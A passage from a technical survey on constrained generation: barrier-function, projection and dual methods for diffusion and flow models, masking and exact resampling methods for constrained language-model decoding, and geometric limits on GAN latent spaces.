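Projection can also make a trained model's later predictions worse, as Christopher and colleagues explain, because it pushes samples towards regions where the model saw little training data. They therefore include the projection in training, comparing the projected prediction with the real example. The model learns to make predictions that remain good after projection, but the sampler must still project.

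### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions come from robotics, where engineers use them to keep a machine within safe limits. The method needs a differentiable function h that is non-negative on the allowed set and negative in F, like the safety margin in the argument for early guidance. For the disc, h(x) = ‖x‖² − 1 works. If v is the velocity that the model proposes, the sampler moves with a velocity u that satisfies

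∇h(x) · u + κ · h(x) ≥ 0,

where κ is a positive constant. The first term is the rate at which h changes. Far from F, h is large and the sample may approach quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so the sample may not move inwards at all. A sample that starts outside F therefore never enters it.

Many velocities satisfy the inequality, and the sampler picks the one closest to v by minimising ‖u − v‖². This is a small quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With one constraint, the answer is u = v if v already satisfies the inequality, and otherwise

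u = v − [ (∇h · v + κh) / ‖∇h‖² ] · ∇h.

At the point (1.1, 0), with κ = 1 and v = (−1, 0.5), this gives u = (−0.095, 0.5). The sample's speed towards the disc drops from 1 to 0.095, while its sideways speed stays at 0.5.

The guarantee assumes continuous movement, and whether it holds with finite steps depends on the shape of F. For this h, a straight step can't enter the disc as long as κ times the step length is at most 1. If the rule were instead to stay inside the disc, a sample moving along the edge would leave it on the next step, because the step is straight and the edge curves inward.

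*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to diffusion models that plan paths for robots. Each output is a sequence of positions that must all avoid obstacles. These planners receive information such as a start and a destination, so they are not fully unconditional, but the obstacle rule acts only on the sampler. Without a safeguard, the lowest value of h in a maze was −0.98 for a simple obstacle and −0.89 for a more complex one. SafeDiffuser raised both to within a millionth of zero. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to computation errors or to movement between steps. The task score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8, and each denoising step took 0.107 seconds instead of 0.007. Classifier guidance had larger violations than SafeDiffuser, at 0.79 and 0.98, and a lower score, at 0.50.

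### Starting inside the forbidden set

Sampling begins with random noise, which may already be in F. The basic inequality then makes h rise towards zero, but h may not reach zero before sampling ends. If h starts at −1 and κ is 5, for example, h may still be −0.007 at the end.

*Safe Flow Matching* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by replacing κ, whenever h is negative, with a coefficient that grows without limit as sampling ends. Let time s run from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished output). With a coefficient of 1/(1 − s), the shortfall shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − s and reaches zero at the end. In 1,000 trials of a simple navigation task, every path avoided the obstacles, compared with 11% of paths from the same flow model without the safeguard. Planning took 0.38 seconds instead of 0.26. The KL divergence between the paths' end points and those in the training data rose slightly,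 from 0.0265 to 0.0291.

Another problem is that a path can be safe but useless. Some positions get stuck against an obstacle while their neighbours end up elsewhere, which leaves a gap that the robot cannot cross. Yang, Jang and Han (2026), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, argue that earlier methods cause these traps by constraining half-finished paths that no robot will ever follow. SafeFlowMatcher first generates a rough path without any constraint, usually in one step, and then corrects it with the inequality

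∇h · u + ε · sign(h − δ) · |h − δ|^ρ ≥ 0,

where δ is a safety margin, ε sets the strength and ρ lies between 0 and 1. An extra term, which disappears before the end, relaxes the inequality early in the correction. Because ρ is less than 1, h reaches the margin in a finite time of at most (δ − h)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ)) after that term disappears. With a shortfall of 1, ρ = 0.5 and ε = 4, this is half the sampling time.

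Yang and colleagues ran each method 100 times in a maze with two obstacles, with a required margin of 0.01 for the barrier methods.

| Method | Lowest value of h | Task score | Paths with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, no safeguard | −0.825 | 1.57 | 0% |
| Flow matching, no safeguard | −1.000 | 1.42 | 0% |
| Classifier guidance | −0.999 | 0.51 | 100% |
| SafeDiffuser, basic version | 0.010 | 1.44 | 100% |
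| SafeDiffuser, relaxed early on | 0.010 | 1.44 | 72% |
| SafeDiffuser, gradually tightened | −0.003 | 1.51 | 69% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0.010 | 1.63 | 0% |

SafeFlowMatcher also stayed safe with only four correction steps, which took 0.023 seconds per path compared with 1.208 for SafeDiffuser. Each step takes about the same time in both, so SafeFlowMatcher is faster because it uses fewer steps.

The two comparisons disagree about SafeDiffuser. Two of its versions kept the full margin in this maze, but Dai and colleagues found that its three versions avoided the obstacles in only 5% to 16% of trials. They attribute this to the unsafe starting points and the randomness of diffusion. The way they counted failures may also matter, because a position that moves toward the boundary from inside an obstacle but stops just short of it still counts as a collision. The other study's margin of 0.01 would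 absorb such errors.

All these guarantees cover only the positions the model generates, not the movement between them. In the disc example, two positions can each be 1.01 from the centre and 0.5 apart, but their midpoint is only 0.98 from the centre, which is inside F. Xiao and colleagues leave the movement between positions to a separate controller on the robot. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) instead use a controller during sampling to refine the path at each denoising step, alongside guidance from barrier functions. They tested the combination on a physical robot arm.

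### Small corrections to a trained flow

Lagrangian Dual Flows, the method of Kurtz and Davydov, removes the violation that ordinary guidance leaves behind. It adds a variable λ that accumulates the violation over time. If the rule is g(x) = 0 and J is the matrix of derivatives of g, the sampler follows

dx/ds = v − Jᵀλ − c · Jᵀg,
dλ/ds = g / (1 − s)².

In the earlier example, guidance with c = 100 left x at 0.01. Here λ would keep growing while x stayed at 0.01, until λ cancelled the model's push. The factor 1/(1 − s)² makes λ respond faster near the end. A forbidden region gives an inequality instead of an equation, and for this case Kurtz and Davydov tested a version that pushes only when λ + c · g is positive.

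They prove that the violation falls to zero as s approaches 1, provided g is smooth and its derivatives never vanish and don't vary too much along the path. The proof for inequalities covers a slightly longer version of the equations than the one they tested. They stress that the guarantee covers only whether the output is allowed, not what distribution it follows.

In a test with six obstacles, the average violation over 20 paths was 0.0059 with ordinary guidance and 0.0002 with Lagrangian Dual Flows. Adding two projection steps at the end reduced the violation to 0.000016. This took 49 milliseconds per path, compared with 3.9 seconds for a barrier method that solved a quadratic program at every step. The quadratic program often had no solution, so Kurtz and Davydov relaxed it, which removed the barrier method's guarantee.

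Park, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *MintFlow*, leave the flow's velocity alone and change a single intermediate state. The sampler runs once and measures the violation H of the finished output. It then looks for the smallest change δ to an earlier state that would bring H to zero if the sampler ran again from there. Let A be the rate at which H responds to small changes in the earlier state, which the method finds by solving an equation backwards along the path. For a single constraint,

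δ = −Aᵀ · H / ‖A‖².

If H is 0.2 and A is (2, 0), then δ is (−0.1, 0). This correction is approximate, but the remaining violation is at most proportional to ‖δ‖², and repeating the procedure reduces it further. Park and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the output distribution moves. The limit is lower when δ is small and when less of the sampling remains.

The model completes the sample after the correction, so the rest of a picture can adapt to the part that changed, which is an advantage over projecting the finished output. In filling in missing parts of cat photographs, MintFlow's constraint error was 0.0005, compared with 0.018 for the next best method, and its FID was 6.5, compared with 14.5. It took 0.19 seconds per picture.

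These tests used equations, such as fixing the known pixels at their given values. To exclude a region instead, one could let H be the amount by which h falls below zero. Allowed samples would then need no correction, and forbidden ones would move just to the boundary, as with projection. *ConicFlow* (Khalafi, Cho and colleagues, 2026) spreads the correction over the whole path and minimises its total squared size, and nearly 100% of outputs were allowed in its tests. But any method that leaves allowed samples alone and moves each forbidden one only as far as necessary will put the entire forbidden mass on the boundary, so it does not give the target distribution.

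### Choosing a satisfaction rate with a yes-or-no checker

*Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a boundary nor a gradient from the checker. The operator chooses a rate b, such as 99.5%, and training aims for a model whose outputs are allowed at least that often. If a share f of the data is forbidden and 1 − f is below b, the ideal solution multiplies the probability of every allowed output by b/(1 − f) and that of every forbidden output by (1 − b)/f. With f = 4% and b = 99.5%, allowed outputs become 1.036 times as likely and forbidden ones an eighth as likely. The relative probabilities of allowed outputs stay the same, so outputs don't pile up on the boundary. However, b must be less than 1 because training minimises the KL divergence of the model from the data, which is infinite if the data includes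 forbidden outputs and the model never produces any.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which way to change a sample, so the method trains a second network, much like Gen-neG's classifier, and uses the gradient of its predictions to adjust the flow's velocity during training. A weight λ balances this adjustment against fitting the data, and λ increases whenever the measured share of allowed outputs is below b.

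Huan and colleagues prove that the share of allowed outputs is at least b minus an error. The error shrinks as the network fits the ideal velocity better and as training gets closer to its optimum. An operator cannot calculate this error for a real network, so they have to estimate the share by sampling. In a two-dimensional test where 96% of the training data was allowed and b was 99.5%, the trained model reached 99.51%. An ordinary flow trained only on the allowed data reached 98.74%, so deleting forbidden examples was again not enough.

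Another comparison of methods used points that had to stay inside a ball, in 8 and 20 dimensions. Distance in the table is the sliced Wasserstein distance from the true distribution, which is lower when two sets of points are more alike. PDM and Physics-Constrained Flow Matching both use projection during sampling.

| Method | Allowed, 8-D | Distance, 8-D | Allowed, 20-D | Distance, 20-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
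| Ordinary flow matching | 97.63% | 0.0193 | 90.92% | 0.0087 |
| PDM | 100% | 0.0200 | 100% | 0.0257 |
| Physics-Constrained Flow Matching | 100% | 0.0284 | 100% | 0.0148 |
| Primal-Dual Flow Matching | 99.91% | 0.0172 | 99.76% | 0.0101 |

The projection methods reached 100% but matched the distribution less well. The comparison leaves out rejection sampling, which could use the same yes-or-no checker. In 20 dimensions, rejecting the ordinary flow's forbidden outputs would block all of them and take only 1.1 draws on average per released output.

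The case for retraining is stronger when the original model rarely succeeds. In one unconditional test, models had to generate patches of a chaotic physical system that satisfied its governing equation within a tolerance. Ordinary flow matching succeeded 14% of the time, and Primal-Dual Flow Matching succeeded 97.7% of the time, close to its target of 98%. After retraining, rejection would need an average of 1.02 draws per released sample instead of 7. The improvement is also in the weights, so it remains when they are published, unlike a separate reflection, projection or barrier step.

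### Forbidden shapes and forbidden meanings

Barrier functions and projection guarantee that h(x) ≥ 0, or that x lies outside a stated region. For an obstacle, an engineer can write h down from its measured position and size. For nudity or libel, h would have to be a trained classifier, and the guarantee would apply only to the set that the classifier labels as forbidden, which may differ from F. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to the content of images, but all their experiments are on robot planning.

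Rejection has the same weakness, but it is much worse for methods that make the smallest possible correction. Suppose the true forbidden disc has a radius of 1.02, but the checker uses a radius of 1. Without a safeguard, 20.4% of samples are forbidden. Rejection with the faulty checker reduces this share to 1.0%, because it misses only the samples in the thin ring between the two circles. Projection onto the checker's circle leaves the share at 20.4%, because every sample it moves is still inside the true disc.

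A safety margin solves this in the geometric case. If the radius could be wrong by up to 0.02, projecting to a radius of 1.05 is enough. Nobody knows the equivalent margin for a classifier of meaning. Changing a few pixels can flip a classifier's output without altering what a person sees, so the nearest picture that the classifier allows may look just as forbidden as the original.

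## What happens when a language model's forbidden tokens are blocked one step at a time?

A language model writes one token at a time, so a sampler can step in before a forbidden text is complete, usually by masking. At each position, the sampler finds every token after which no allowed text is possible, sets their probabilities to zero, rescales the rest to sum to one and draws from them. If the rule is exact and the text reaches a proper end, the output is never in F, however poor the model. But masking has much the same fault as projection. It keeps the beginning of a text that would have ended in F and changes only what follows, so the result may still be close to the forbidden original.

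### Tracking a rule with an automaton

To mask correctly, the sampler must determine at every position which tokens can still lead to an allowed text. For many rules, it can do this with a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the text one symbol at a time and updates its state after each. For a rule that a string of bits must not contain "11", three states are enough. The automaton starts in the first state, moves to the second after a 1, and returns to the first after a 0. A second 1 in a row takes it to the third state, which it can never leave, so the sampler blocks any symbol that leads there.

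For a banned word, each state of the automaton corresponds to the number of its letters that the text has just matched. After "bom", a "b" completes the word "bomb" and the automaton enters the state with no exit. Any other letter sends it back towards the start. The sampler can work out in advance which tokens each state forbids, so masking requires little more than looking up a list at each position.

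Finite automata can't handle brackets nested arbitrarily deep, because a fixed number of states can track only a limited number of open brackets. Programming languages therefore usually need a context-free grammar (a set of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases) and a parser that keeps a record of which brackets are open.

### Why a banned word needs more than a banned token

A language model can write the same forbidden word using different sequences of tokens. If the vocabulary contains all the pieces, there are eight ways to split "bomb", including the single token "bomb", "b" followed by "omb", and four separate letters. A 12-letter word can have up to 2,048 splits. Blocking only the usual token leaves the other splits available, and rescaling the remaining probabilities makes them more likely than before.

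Even a list of all eight would miss some cases. A token such as "mbard" starts inside the banned string and runs past its end, so "bo" followed by "mbard" also spells out "bomb". The sampler can reliably catch such cases by feeding each candidate token's letters to the automaton one by one and blocking the token if the banned string appears at any point. However, this would wrongly block the word "bombard". To allow that word, the rule must require a space or punctuation mark before and after the banned string.

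Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) describe related problems in computer code in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*. They point out that an earlier method could accept a long token with a valid beginning and an invalid ending. In their system, the rule changes as the program grows, and one token may cover the end of one segment and the start of the next. The system then uses token healing, which keeps the part that fits the first segment and requires the next token to begin with that part again. Finding the forbidden tokens for every new rule would be slow, so the system draws a token, checks its letters, and draws another if it fails, which was more than three times as fast.

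### How masking changes the odds

Suppose a model produces three bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, and "11" is forbidden. Three of the eight possible outputs contain it (011, 110 and 111), so the forbidden mass is 3/8. The target distribution gives each of the other five outputs a probability of 1/5.

Masking makes some allowed strings more likely than others, although the target gives them all equal probability. After a 1, the sampler blocks another 1, so the next bit must be 0. All three bits are free choices in 000 and 001, so each string has probability 1/8. Masking forces one bit in 010, 100 and 101, so each has probability 1/4. The imbalance can grow with length. For strings of 20 bits, masking makes 1010…10 appear 1,024 times as often as 20 zeros, even though the two are still equally likely under the target.

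There is a general formula for this in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026). Let aₜ be the total probability that the model gives to the unblocked tokens at step t. A masked sampler then produces an allowed text x with probability

q(x) = p(x) / (a₁ · a₂ · … · a_T).

After blocking the forbidden tokens at each step, the sampler divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their sum so that they add up to one. The more likely the blocked tokens were, the more this division raises the probability of the text being written. Masking therefore favours texts in which forbidden tokens were likely along the way.

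To find what is missing, let c(u) be the probability that the model, continuing freely from a beginning u, ends with an allowed text. Under the original model, a text starts with u and turns out to be allowed with probability p(u) · c(u). Dividing by 1 − p(F) gives the probability that a text from the target starts with u. The target's probability for the next token v is the ratio of this quantity for uv to the same quantity for u:

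r(v | u) = p(v | u) · c(uv) / c(u).

Masking replaces c(uv) with 1 whenever c(uv) is above zero. In the example, c is 5/8 before any bit is written, 3/4 after an initial 0, and 1/2 after an initial 1. The first bit should therefore be 0 with probability (1/2 × 3/4) ÷ 5/8 = 3/5, but masking makes this probability 1/2. For text, c(u) plays the same role as 1 − π(x_t) in guidance for diffusion models.

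Computing c exactly means adding up the probabilities of all the allowed continuations. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the next three tokens alone can be chosen in about 2 × 10¹⁵ ways. *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2025) notes that the calculation is intractable even for the rule that a sentence must end in "dog".

### When the distortion matters

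The total distortion from masking can't exceed p(F), the probability that the original model produces a forbidden text. Masking is equivalent to drawing each token from the original model and redrawing only when the token is blocked. Every ending after a blocked token is forbidden, so the original model draws a blocked token in exactly a share p(F) of its texts. Masking leaves all other texts unchanged. It is therefore as close to the original, in total variation, as any sampler that avoids F can be, and it is also within p(F) of the target. If 1% of texts are forbidden, masking changes the probability of any kind of output by at most one percentage point relative to the target. This assumes that generation always reaches a valid end.

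The distortion matters more when a rule forbids most of what the model would write. *AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code completion, in which the prompt calls for the rank of a matrix in version 2.0 of the software library PyTorch. The model gives a probability of 57.44% to the function name `matrix_rank`, which no longer works in that version, and 19.21% to `linalg.matrix_rank`, which does. It gives 0.20% to `matrix_power`, which exists but calculates something else. Masking allows the sampler to write `matrix_` because some valid names begin that way, but then blocks `rank`, to which the model gives 99.59% at that point. The sampler has to continue with something else, and the probability of `matrix_power` rises from 0.20% to 57.70%.

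AdapTrack corrects this by going back to the first token. When it finds that `rank` is blocked, it calculates that `matrix` should have had a probability of about 0.55% instead of 60.46%. It therefore keeps `matrix` with a probability of about 0.9% and otherwise chooses a different first token.

Reddy and colleagues found a similar loss on arithmetic problems when a model had to answer in JSON, a standard data format. The model would normally start with ordinary words, and forcing it to start with a bracket leads it into text to which it assigns low probability. They had the model write a free draft first and then produce the JSON with the draft in view, which makes the required symbols more probable before masking begins. For a small one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on one set of problems rose from 15.2% to 39.0%. The method does not recover the original target, because the draft changes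 the distribution that the mask acts on.

### Learning the missing factor from earlier samples

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Kanghee Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, estimates c from earlier samples. The estimate starts at 1 for every beginning. Each sample reveals some blocked tokens, and the method lowers its estimate for the beginnings that lead to them. Later samples use the updated estimates, with masking still in place.

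The three-bit example shows why the probabilities of early samples can be badly off. Suppose the first sample is 101. The sampler has now found that 11 is a dead end, so it correctly lowers c(1) to 1/2. But it has not yet visited 01, so its estimate of c(0) is still 1, when the true value is 3/4. In the next draw, 010 has a probability of 1/3, which is further from the correct 1/5 than the 1/4 it has under masking.

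The estimates converge to the correct values, but this can take thousands of samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test on database scripts in which the first 100 samples from this method matched the target even less well than samples from ordinary masking did.

Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or CARS, stores the same kind of information but is exact from the first sample. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, keep the known dead ends in a tree whose branches are beginnings of texts. Each node u holds a number c̃(u), the probability of avoiding all known dead ends from there on. The algorithm repeats four steps:

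1. Draw a text, choosing each token v with probability p(v | u) · c̃(uv) / c̃(u).
2. Release the text if it is allowed, and discard it otherwise.
3. Go back along the text and record every token that would have made it invalid at any position, even if the text itself was allowed.
4. Set c̃ to zero for these dead ends and update the nodes above them. If c̃(uv) falls by some amount, c̃(u) falls by that amount times p(v | u).

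After 101, the tree contains the dead end 11, so c̃(1) is 1/2 and the value at the root is 3/4. The next draw has six possible results, each with probability 1/6: the five allowed strings and 011, which the algorithm has not yet ruled out. The algorithm rejects 011 if it draws it, so the five allowed strings remain equally likely. Grammar-aligned decoding instead blocks the final 1 and turns 011 into 010, which raises the probability of 010 to 1/3.

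Removing dead ends can only raise the acceptance rate. It never changes the relative probabilities of allowed texts, so the output always follows the target distribution. An operator who runs short of memory can stop updating the tree at any time and still draw exact samples.

Ordinary adaptive rejection sampling also records dead ends, but only those it has drawn. In one programming task, only one of 128,256 tokens was valid as the first token. CARS ruled out all the others after a single query to the grammar, whereas the ordinary version would have had to draw each of the 128,255 invalid tokens to do the same.

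Parys and colleagues tested the methods on fuzzing, which feeds a program many varied inputs to find bugs. They prompted language models to write the starting inputs, which had to follow a grammar. In some cases, ordinary adaptive rejection still discarded over 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples, while CARS had reduced its rejection rate to between 70% and 95% after 100 samples. The table shows how many texts Llama-3.1-8B had to generate to obtain 100 valid ones when the prompt did not include the grammar. "First token only" is a variant of CARS that rules out only invalid first tokens.

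| Method | JSON | SQL tests | XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 |
| Adaptive rejection | over 2,000 | over 2,000 | over 2,000 |
| First token only | 601 | 1,960 | 893 |
| CARS | 130 | 1,004 | 440 |

CARS's advantage was smaller when the prompt included the grammar. Ordinary adaptive rejection then needed about 413 attempts to produce 100 valid XML files, and CARS needed about 215. On the SQL tests with the grammar in the prompt, CARS ran out of attempts with two of the three models. When the grammar required a line that the model almost never wrote, fewer than 0.1% of CARS's samples were valid.

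CARS also helps little when dead ends share few beginnings. A ban on the letter "e" is probably such a case. Almost every long text breaks it, but the violations follow countless different beginnings, and learning about one doesn't help the sampler avoid the others. The tree helps just as little when the banned word is rare, but plain rejection already needs few attempts in that case.

### Weighting a batch or revising one text

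Sequential Monte Carlo corrects masking by comparing several unfinished texts, called particles. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. At each step, the sampler adds a token allowed by the mask to each particle and gives the particle a weight. In the simplest version, the weight is aₜ, the share of probability that the mask left unblocked. The sampler then draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to the weights, copying some and dropping others.

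In the three-bit example, half the particles start with 0 and half with 1. At the second bit, those starting with 1 get a weight of 1/2 because masking blocked half of their probability, while the rest get a weight of 1. After the redraw, two thirds start with 0 and one third with 1. Weighting and redrawing again at the third bit gives each of the five allowed strings a probability of 1/5. These proportions are exact only as the number of particles goes to infinity. With few particles, chance strongly affects the proportions, and repeated copying can leave a batch of near-duplicates descended from one or two early particles.

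Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, revises one complete text many times. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a masked sample, choose a point in it at random, and write a new ending from there, again with masking. They replace the old text w with the new text w′ with probability

min{ 1, p(w′) · q(w | w′) / ( p(w) · q(w′ | w) ) },

where q(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ from w. This needs only probabilities under the original model and the proposal, so nobody has to calculate the forbidden mass. If the sampler always rewrites the whole text, the ratio is simply the product of the aₜ for the new text divided by the product for the old one. A move from 101 to 000 always succeeds, while the reverse move succeeds half the time, which undoes masking's preference for 101.

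Every text in the chain is allowed, and the distribution gets steadily closer to the target. After ten revisions, the version that rewrote the whole text had a measured KL divergence about one fifth that of masking. There is no general rule for how many revisions are enough.

Matching the target more closely helped in fuzzing. With inputs from the best MCMC version, the fuzzer reached 33.7% of the branches in SQLite, a database program, compared with 28.3% with inputs from masking. But the version closest to the target did not reach the most branches, so closeness explains only part of the gain. When Parys and colleagues compared the methods on an XML parser, CARS reached about 7,980 lines of code, MCMC about 7,960, and masking 7,120. CARS needed 440 generated texts to do this, while MCMC needed 1,000.

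### Finishing within a token limit

Masking can keep every step valid and still produce an invalid text. For example, a model writing JSON may keep opening brackets and reach the maximum length before closing them. Each new bracket is allowed because the model could still close them all later. Dang and colleagues point out that widely used masking systems do not prevent this, because they check only whether a valid ending of any length exists.

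The solution is to work backwards from the token limit before generating any text. With no tokens left, a state of the automaton is good only if the text is complete and valid. With one token left, a state is good if some token leads from it to one of those states. Repeating this for every position gives a table of the states from which the text can still finish in time. At each step, the sampler blocks any token that leads to a state not listed for the next position. For example, if a text must close all its brackets within six tokens and begins with three opening brackets, the next three tokens must all be closing brackets.

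Dang and colleagues tested this on prompted function calls written in JSON, with a limit of 128 tokens. Ordinary masking with 16 particles satisfied the rule 95.4% of the time, and masking with the backward table satisfied it every time. The table increased the running time only slightly, from 1.83 to 1.86 milliseconds per token. It matters when the rule also requires something, such as a closing bracket or a complete sentence. A simple word ban does not need it, because stopping a text early cannot add banned words.

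The backward table records only whether a valid ending exists, so the distortion remains. To estimate how likely a valid ending is, Dang and colleagues train a simpler model to imitate the language model. This hidden Markov model moves at random among a fixed number of hidden states and generates each token based only on its current state. Later tokens depend on earlier ones only through that state, so a computer can add up the probabilities of all possible endings without listing them.

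They combine each hidden state with each state of the automaton and again work backwards from the limit. This time the table holds the total probability of all valid endings from each combination, which is an estimate of c. The sampler uses this estimate to adjust the next-token probabilities, and sequential Monte Carlo corrects for the remaining difference between the two models.

In the function-calling test, the combined method was correct 70.5% of the time with four particles, while ordinary masking was correct 69.7% of the time with 16 particles. But with its largest hidden Markov model, the combined method took ten times as long per token as unconstrained generation. The combined method also relies on the correction. On database queries with a single particle, where there is no correction, it was correct 56.2% of the time, compared with 59.8% for ordinary masking.

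### Exact decoding for text diffusion

Ordinary masking doesn't apply to text diffusion models, because they predict all the blank positions separately instead of writing from left to right. If a two-character text must be a number, both "1." and ".1" are valid. But a sampler that fills the positions independently may combine the first character of ".1" with the second character of "1." and write "..", which isn't a number. The attempts to steer such models away from a negation set had the same problem with combinations of tokens.

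The independence that causes this problem also makes an exact solution possible. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, again work backwards through the positions. Let pᵢ(v) be the model's probability for token v at position i, and let s·v be the state that the automaton reaches from state s after reading v. At the end of the text, B(s) is 1 for valid final states and 0 for the rest. For earlier positions,

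Bᵢ₋₁(s) = Σ pᵢ(v) · Bᵢ(s·v),

with the sum taken over all tokens v. This is exactly the probability of a valid ending, because the prediction at each position does not depend on the tokens chosen elsewhere. The sampler then fills the positions in order, choosing v with probability pᵢ(v) · Bᵢ(s·v) / Bᵢ₋₁(s). For three independent random bits with "11" forbidden, this gives each allowed string a probability of 1/5.

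The diffusion sampler draws a complete valid text in this way, then keeps some of the tokens, blanks out the rest and predicts them again. The final text is always valid. However, the method is exact only within each step, so the distribution of finished texts may still differ from the target, which Dang and Ermon describe as intractable.

The automaton must also be deterministic, meaning that each symbol leads from a given state to only one next state. Otherwise the method counts some texts more than once and makes them too likely. This requirement can be a practical obstacle because deterministic automata are sometimes far larger. For one set of database query rules, a non-deterministic automaton that read single characters needed about 8,000 states, while the deterministic one needed about 57,000.

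The gains were largest when the model drew its tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable ones. On one set of prompts, the constraint raised the share of Dream-7B's sampled function calls that were valid from 31% to 100%, and the share that were correct from 22.3% to 69.0%. Going through the positions one after another more than doubled the running time. Dang and Ermon reduced the extra time to 4% by sampling the automaton's state at the middle of the text first, then repeating this within each half in parallel.

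### Banning expressions and banning meanings

Most of these experiments are about formats that a text must follow, but Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck also tested a ban on a list of toxic expressions. Their method first lets the model write a complete draft, which may contain banned expressions. For each position, it then works out how probable every token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. It treats the positions as independent, so it can apply the ban exactly, as in text diffusion, and draw new versions that all obey it. It then weights these versions to correct for the independence approximation and picks one.

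They illustrate this with the sentence "He's full of sh!t", which becomes "He's full time employed". A masked sampler would already have written "He's full of" and would have to finish the insult some other way. The new method can also change earlier words, so it is less likely to leave a thinly disguised version of what the model was about to write. The output only approximates the target distribution, but it never contains a banned expression. They report that banning these expressions also made the model's writing less toxic in general, and that the method outperformed similar approaches.

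But a list can contain only what the people who wrote it thought of, and much of what people find offensive doesn't depend on any particular word. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "he's got some attitude!", which is snide although every word in it is harmless. A threat or a libel can also consist of ordinary words, and banning those words would block a lot of innocent text. An automaton doesn't help because nobody can write down the states it would need.

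Their alternative uses a verifier, a classifier that scores a whole text for a quality such as toxicity. For each likely next token, the method quickly drafts one possible continuation and scores it with the verifier. It then uses the verifier's gradient to estimate the scores of many similar continuations without writing them out. The average of these scores is an estimate of c for that token, which the sampler uses to adjust the token's probability. In tests on toxicity, sentiment and topic, the outputs had the desired quality more than 95% of the time, with no loss of fluency.

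This loses the guarantee that masking provides. Rejecting the remaining failures would restore it with little extra computation, but only for texts that the verifier judges correctly.

Some rules about meaning can become rules about tokens if the language is narrow enough. Li, Rahili and Zhao did this for a simplified programming language used to script a video game. Their parser tracks which variables exist at each point and what type of value each one holds, so the sampler can block a reference to something undefined before the model finishes writing it. With further restrictions on the language, they prove that every script will run to the end without an error. These restrictions remove the features that would make this undecidable, which is possible for game scripts but not for ordinary prose.

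## Can the latent space or the weights be edited so that forbidden outputs disappear?

Guidance, projection and masking act during sampling, so they are easier to remove than an edit to the generator itself. The requirements for such an edit are easiest to see in a GAN, which turns one random vector z into one output G(z).

The space of these vectors is the latent space. The forbidden outputs come from the preimage of F, the set of all z for which G(z) is in F. The Gaussian probability of the preimage is the forbidden mass. If the sampler draws z from the Gaussian restricted to the rest of the latent space, its outputs follow the target distribution r exactly.

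This is just rejection sampling unless the preimage can be recognised without running G and the checker. Sometimes the preimage has a simple shape. *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models* (Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that planes separate many attributes of faces in latent space. Suppose the preimage of F is everything beyond such a plane, w · z > t, where w is a unit vector. For a forbidden mass of 11%, t is about 1.23. The sampler can draw the component of z along w from a Gaussian cut off above 1.23 and the other components as usual, without wasting any draws. With a real generator, a plane only approximates the preimage, so some forbidden outputs remain and some allowed ones disappear.

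### Why a continuous generator cannot jump over a gap

Cutting a region out of the latent space can split the rest into separate pieces. Changing the weights avoids this because the Gaussian over latents still covers the whole space.

Suppose the allowed outputs form two separate regions, and everything between them is forbidden. If one latent vector leads to the first region and another leads to the second, the output changes continuously along the straight line between the two vectors, so it crosses the forbidden gap at some point. The latent vectors around that point have positive probability. A generator that produces outputs in both regions must therefore sometimes produce forbidden ones, whatever its weights.

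How often this happens depends on how steep the generator is. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, which means that moving z by a distance d moves the output by at most L · d. Crossing a gap of width D then takes a latent distance of at least D/L. If the islands are equally likely, the least probable region that can separate them is a flat strip through the centre of the Gaussian, with probability

2Φ(D/2L) − 1,

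where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x. This is 4% when D/L is 0.1, and 0.4% when D/L is 0.01. Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, use the same geometric fact to limit a GAN's precision, which is the share of its outputs that fall where real data can. They also prove that, for a fixed gap and steepness, the limit falls towards zero as the number of islands grows, because more islands need more borders. The best arrangement, according to Issenhuth and colleagues, divides the latent space into equal cones that meet at the centre, provided it has enough dimensions. GANs tend to learn something close to this on their own.

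A steeper generator has a narrower strip, but the required steepness can be extreme. *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) gives a lower bound for an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart. To reproduce the mixture exactly, the steepness L must be at least σ · exp(d²/8σ²), which is nearly 3,000 when σ = 1 and d = 8. Developers often limit L to keep training stable.

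The limit applies only when F separates the allowed outputs from one another. A continuous generator can avoid a forbidden disc in the middle of a square, and it can stop drawing zeros by sending their latent vectors to other digits. But it can't remove every malformed shape that lies between the digits it still draws. Experiments by Salmona and colleagues suggest that diffusion models escape the limit. The sampler applies its network many times, so the combined map from noise to output can be very steep even if the network is not.

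### Discarding latent vectors that lead into the gaps

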